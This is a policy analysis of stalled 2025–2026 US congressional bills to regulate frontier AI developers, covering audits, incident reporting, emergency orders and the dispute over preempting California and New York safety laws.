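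The House proposals became stricter after the elections. On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that included corrective orders, a dedicated Commerce Department office and wider incident reporting. The corrective orders matter most because they would let the government require a developer to fix a serious but less urgent problem. Under the July text, a developer could reject a verifier's recommendation, and an emergency order required an imminent catastrophe.

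Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with outside checks. It would also create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and states could still set stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders.

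They released that text as a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would go further by requiring government approval before a company released an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called the SAFE AI and MONITOR texts the strongest to date and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. All three bills would give a new Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models.

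### Objections and replies

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, answered this kind of concern by pointing out that the bill's main duties apply to a handful of companies and not to startups. Those companies could afford the paperwork. The company in the example spends about $1.3 billion a year on AI, so even $20 million in compliance costs would add only 1.5 percent.

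Delay is a more serious problem. A provisional emergency order could take a company's main product off the market for up to 45 days, and courts could not review the order itself during that time, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing, but a company could still lose customers to a rival because of a mistaken order.

Newsom's objection that a cheap model can be dangerous also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Another flaw is that a company must pass both dollar tests to count as a large developer. A laboratory that spent $8 billion on AI and sold nothing would therefore need neither a framework nor an audit. It would still have to disclose incidents and publish reports on the models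 it released, and the secretary could still stop its models. Those provisions partly answer the objection, but Congress could easily close the gap by making spending alone sufficient and letting the department lower the thresholds.

Auditors' independence is harder to ensure because developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill prohibits financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor, bars payments that depend on the result and makes a verifier's license conditional on independence from the industry. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report on that independence every year. Licensed verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful, though they could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

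Private verifiers may also have too few customers for a healthy market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a different federal framework, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent. A private verifier with only five possible clients has a strong incentive not to offend any of them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers if a sound market develops.

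But the government might not have enough qualified people either. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that mandatory testing works only as well as the testing agency can keep up with new releases. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and the department would then have to license verifiers and review every incident developers reported. The bill authorizes no new money for this work, and its fees cover only the register of developers. Romney's bill authorized funding, and its plan to borrow specialists from other agencies would have helped.

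Using private verifiers reduces the department's workload but takes time. If the act took effect on January 1, 2027 and the department issued its first license on the day its rules were due, the largest developers would have until about the end of June 2028 to hire a verifier. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors sooner, by December 31, 2026.

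## One national rule: the dispute over state laws and why the bills stalled

Congress could not put duties on frontier developers without deciding what would happen to state laws that already did so. By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws, and Republicans had spent a year trying to override state AI rules. They first tried to override the rules without replacing them. When that failed, some offered federal duties on developers in exchange for preemption.

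### The state laws at stake

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

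New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework there too, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, neither law prohibits developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

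### Should Congress override them?

Supporters of one national rule argue that a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, unlike a carmaker, which can build a separate version for California. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. Each new state law can also bring its own deadlines, definitions and auditors. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of fifty. Supporters of preemption also argue that every month a company spends on duplicate paperwork helps its Chinese competitors.

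So far the duplication is mild. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and neither state requires anything that the other forbids. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. More state laws could make the patchwork worse, but the argument about competition with China applies to any costly rule, including a federal one.

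The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so Congress can clearly replace these state laws, but that power does not invalidate them before Congress acts. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales, although most of the farms it affected were in other states.

Opponents of preemption reply that state laws are the only ones in the country that require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, so overriding them without a federal replacement would leave only the developers' voluntary promises. States also give Congress something to copy. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53.

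This is a very good argument against overriding state laws first and writing federal ones later, but it is much less persuasive against overriding them with a federal law that is at least as strict and already in force. Most of the dispute since 2025 has been about how close each proposal came to providing such a law.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws aimed at AI models or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, so supporters could hope to pass the moratorium without Democrats.

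Senate rules require the contents of a budget reconciliation bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban on state AI laws a condition for receiving new federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt several kinds of law, as long as those laws did not burden AI disproportionately.

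The exemptions did not convince critics. In statements that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that almost all of the ELVIS Act's burden falls on AI companies, so the exemption might not protect it. The National Consumers League warned that the moratorium could apply to rules on telemarketing and political advertising.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn did not oppose all preemption either. In March 2026 she released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

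Supporters soon tried again. H.R. 5388, a House bill from September 2025, combined a moratorium with a national AI framework (GovInfo). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered attaching it to the defense bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for it.

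Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Finally, it called for Trump's advisers to recommend a preemption statute to Congress.

The last request shows the limits of the order, since a president can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. To defeat SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law. A preemption statute would make the government's case much easier, because judges would only have to decide whether the statute covered the state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, and SB 53 took effect on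 January 1.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

After these failures, supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes and had to offer something in return. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which the Institute for Law and AI said would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Trahan wanted more oversight of developers. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on model development.

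The draft went well beyond catastrophic risk. According to a Q&A from Representative Trahan's office (2026), it would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office argued that this would spare startups and open-source developers, since the federal transparency duties would apply only at the frontier. The draft would also have displaced part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. NIST would have written voluntary standards to replace that binding requirement.

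Few people liked the draft. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that it replaced minimum standards set by states with a federal limit on how strict the rules could be. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), Trahan also faced opposition from progressives in her own state. The Institute for Law and AI wanted Congress to reject the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

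The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, overrides state law only on catastrophic risk. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the earlier draft, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

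### What the July clause would do

The House text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The clause is narrower than the June version but has no end date.

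The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that it protects existing laws. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill would displace.

Suppose California requires frontier developers to report every critical safety incident to the state within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act's federal deadline is normally 72 hours. The table shows what would happen to California's rule under each proposal.

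| Proposal | Effect on state laws | California's 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | Blocked, with no federal reporting duty instead |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about model development | Probably blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent ban on new duties in three areas | Blocked, and the 72-hour federal deadline applies |
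| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Federal floor | Survives alongside the federal deadline |

Trahan changed the bill's national rule to a floor in her updated summary on November 19. She announced that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under a floor, a developer would have to report to California within 24 hours and to the Commerce Department within 72. That keeps the states as a check, but it also lets the strictest state set the standard for the whole country again, which supporters of preemption wanted to stop.

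The July clause also has a timing problem. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause includes no such delay. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, California could have lost its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that day, with the federal replacement not due until January 2028. Delaying preemption until the federal duties apply would solve this, and one of the responses to the bill collected by Capitol Releases includes that request.

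Gaps in the federal duties would also become harder to fill. For example, a state could not require a framework or an audit from a laboratory that the federal bill exempts for having no revenue.

However, the clause covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside those areas, so they would probably survive. A rule like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk might survive too. Developers would surely argue in court that such a ban undermined the federal system, and the outcome is hard to predict. If the ban were upheld, a bill meant to create one national standard would block California's reporting and audit requirements but allow a much stricter rule, which would be an odd result.

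### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published any text by mid-September, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

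The commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two years after the veto, leading Senate Republicans were discussing a federal bill with two of SB 1047's main features, a legal standard of care and a way to stop a dangerous release.

The senators could not agree on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the bill the most likely route to action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go.

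The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Semafor that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Frustrated by the delay, he said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

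### Why the bills stalled

The election calendar is the simplest explanation, but it accounts for only a few months of a two-year delay. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". Congress kept legislating after the election, however. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on an energy bill that would make data centers pay for their own grid upgrades (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). That bill had bipartisan support and Trump's endorsement, while the frontier bills had some bipartisan support but no endorsement from Trump.

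Committee jurisdiction does not explain much either. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, which can slow a bill down, but in the Senate, Cruz's committee had a clear claim to jurisdiction and he could schedule a markup himself. He had planned one before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Industry lobbying probably had some effect, although its influence on any one bill is hard to measure. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Members of Congress would have noticed when it soon made Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, its first target. But companies do not always get what they want. Leaders in both chambers agreed to put chip controls in the defense bill despite Nvidia's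 campaign against them.

Preemption was a bigger obstacle. Republicans wanted it in exchange for federal duties, while many Democrats would not give up state laws for duties they considered weak. Each side had enough votes in the Senate to block the other. But preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because in September the senators were also divided over government testing. And in 2024, before preemption became a major dispute, Congress did not pass even the two bills on voluntary testing and evaluation.

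Trump's opposition to regulation made a deal harder to reach. He wanted state laws gone but disliked federal duties on developers, so Republicans had little reason to make large concessions. Thune and Cruz negotiated anyway, and they might have brought Trump a bill if they had agreed with Klobuchar on its contents. The best explanation is therefore that the two parties disagreed about how much power the government should have over developers, and that preemption and the threat of a veto made compromise harder.

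### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January 3, 2027. Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, were soon competing to lead the Senate majority, and AI became an issue in the contest. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the plan to support outside evaluation of models and address cyber and biological risks. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

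Hickenlooper also proposed a Senate select committee on AI to work alongside the existing committees. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen responded by proposing instead to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, create a joint committee with the House and strengthen the oversight powers of existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The bills would require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create.

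A select committee could help senators learn about a fast-moving subject, and the Senate can create one without the House or the president. But hiring staff and holding hearings would take months, and the Senate's AI working group already did much of this in 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Committee would still have to approve any frontier bill unless the Senate gave the new committee the power to send bills to the floor, as it did for its Select Committee on Intelligence. A joint committee would be harder to set up because both chambers must agree to it. Since jurisdiction was not the main reason the bills stalled, Van Hollen's promise to move bills matters more than either committee.

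Passing the bills will still require Republican votes. Hickenlooper's letter estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to end debate, which takes 60 votes, and 11 to override a veto, which takes 67 if every senator votes. On December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described preventing those harms as the party's next goal. Trahan's federal floor may make the FRONTIER Act more attractive to Democrats, but it also takes away what Republicans were supposed to get from the trade.
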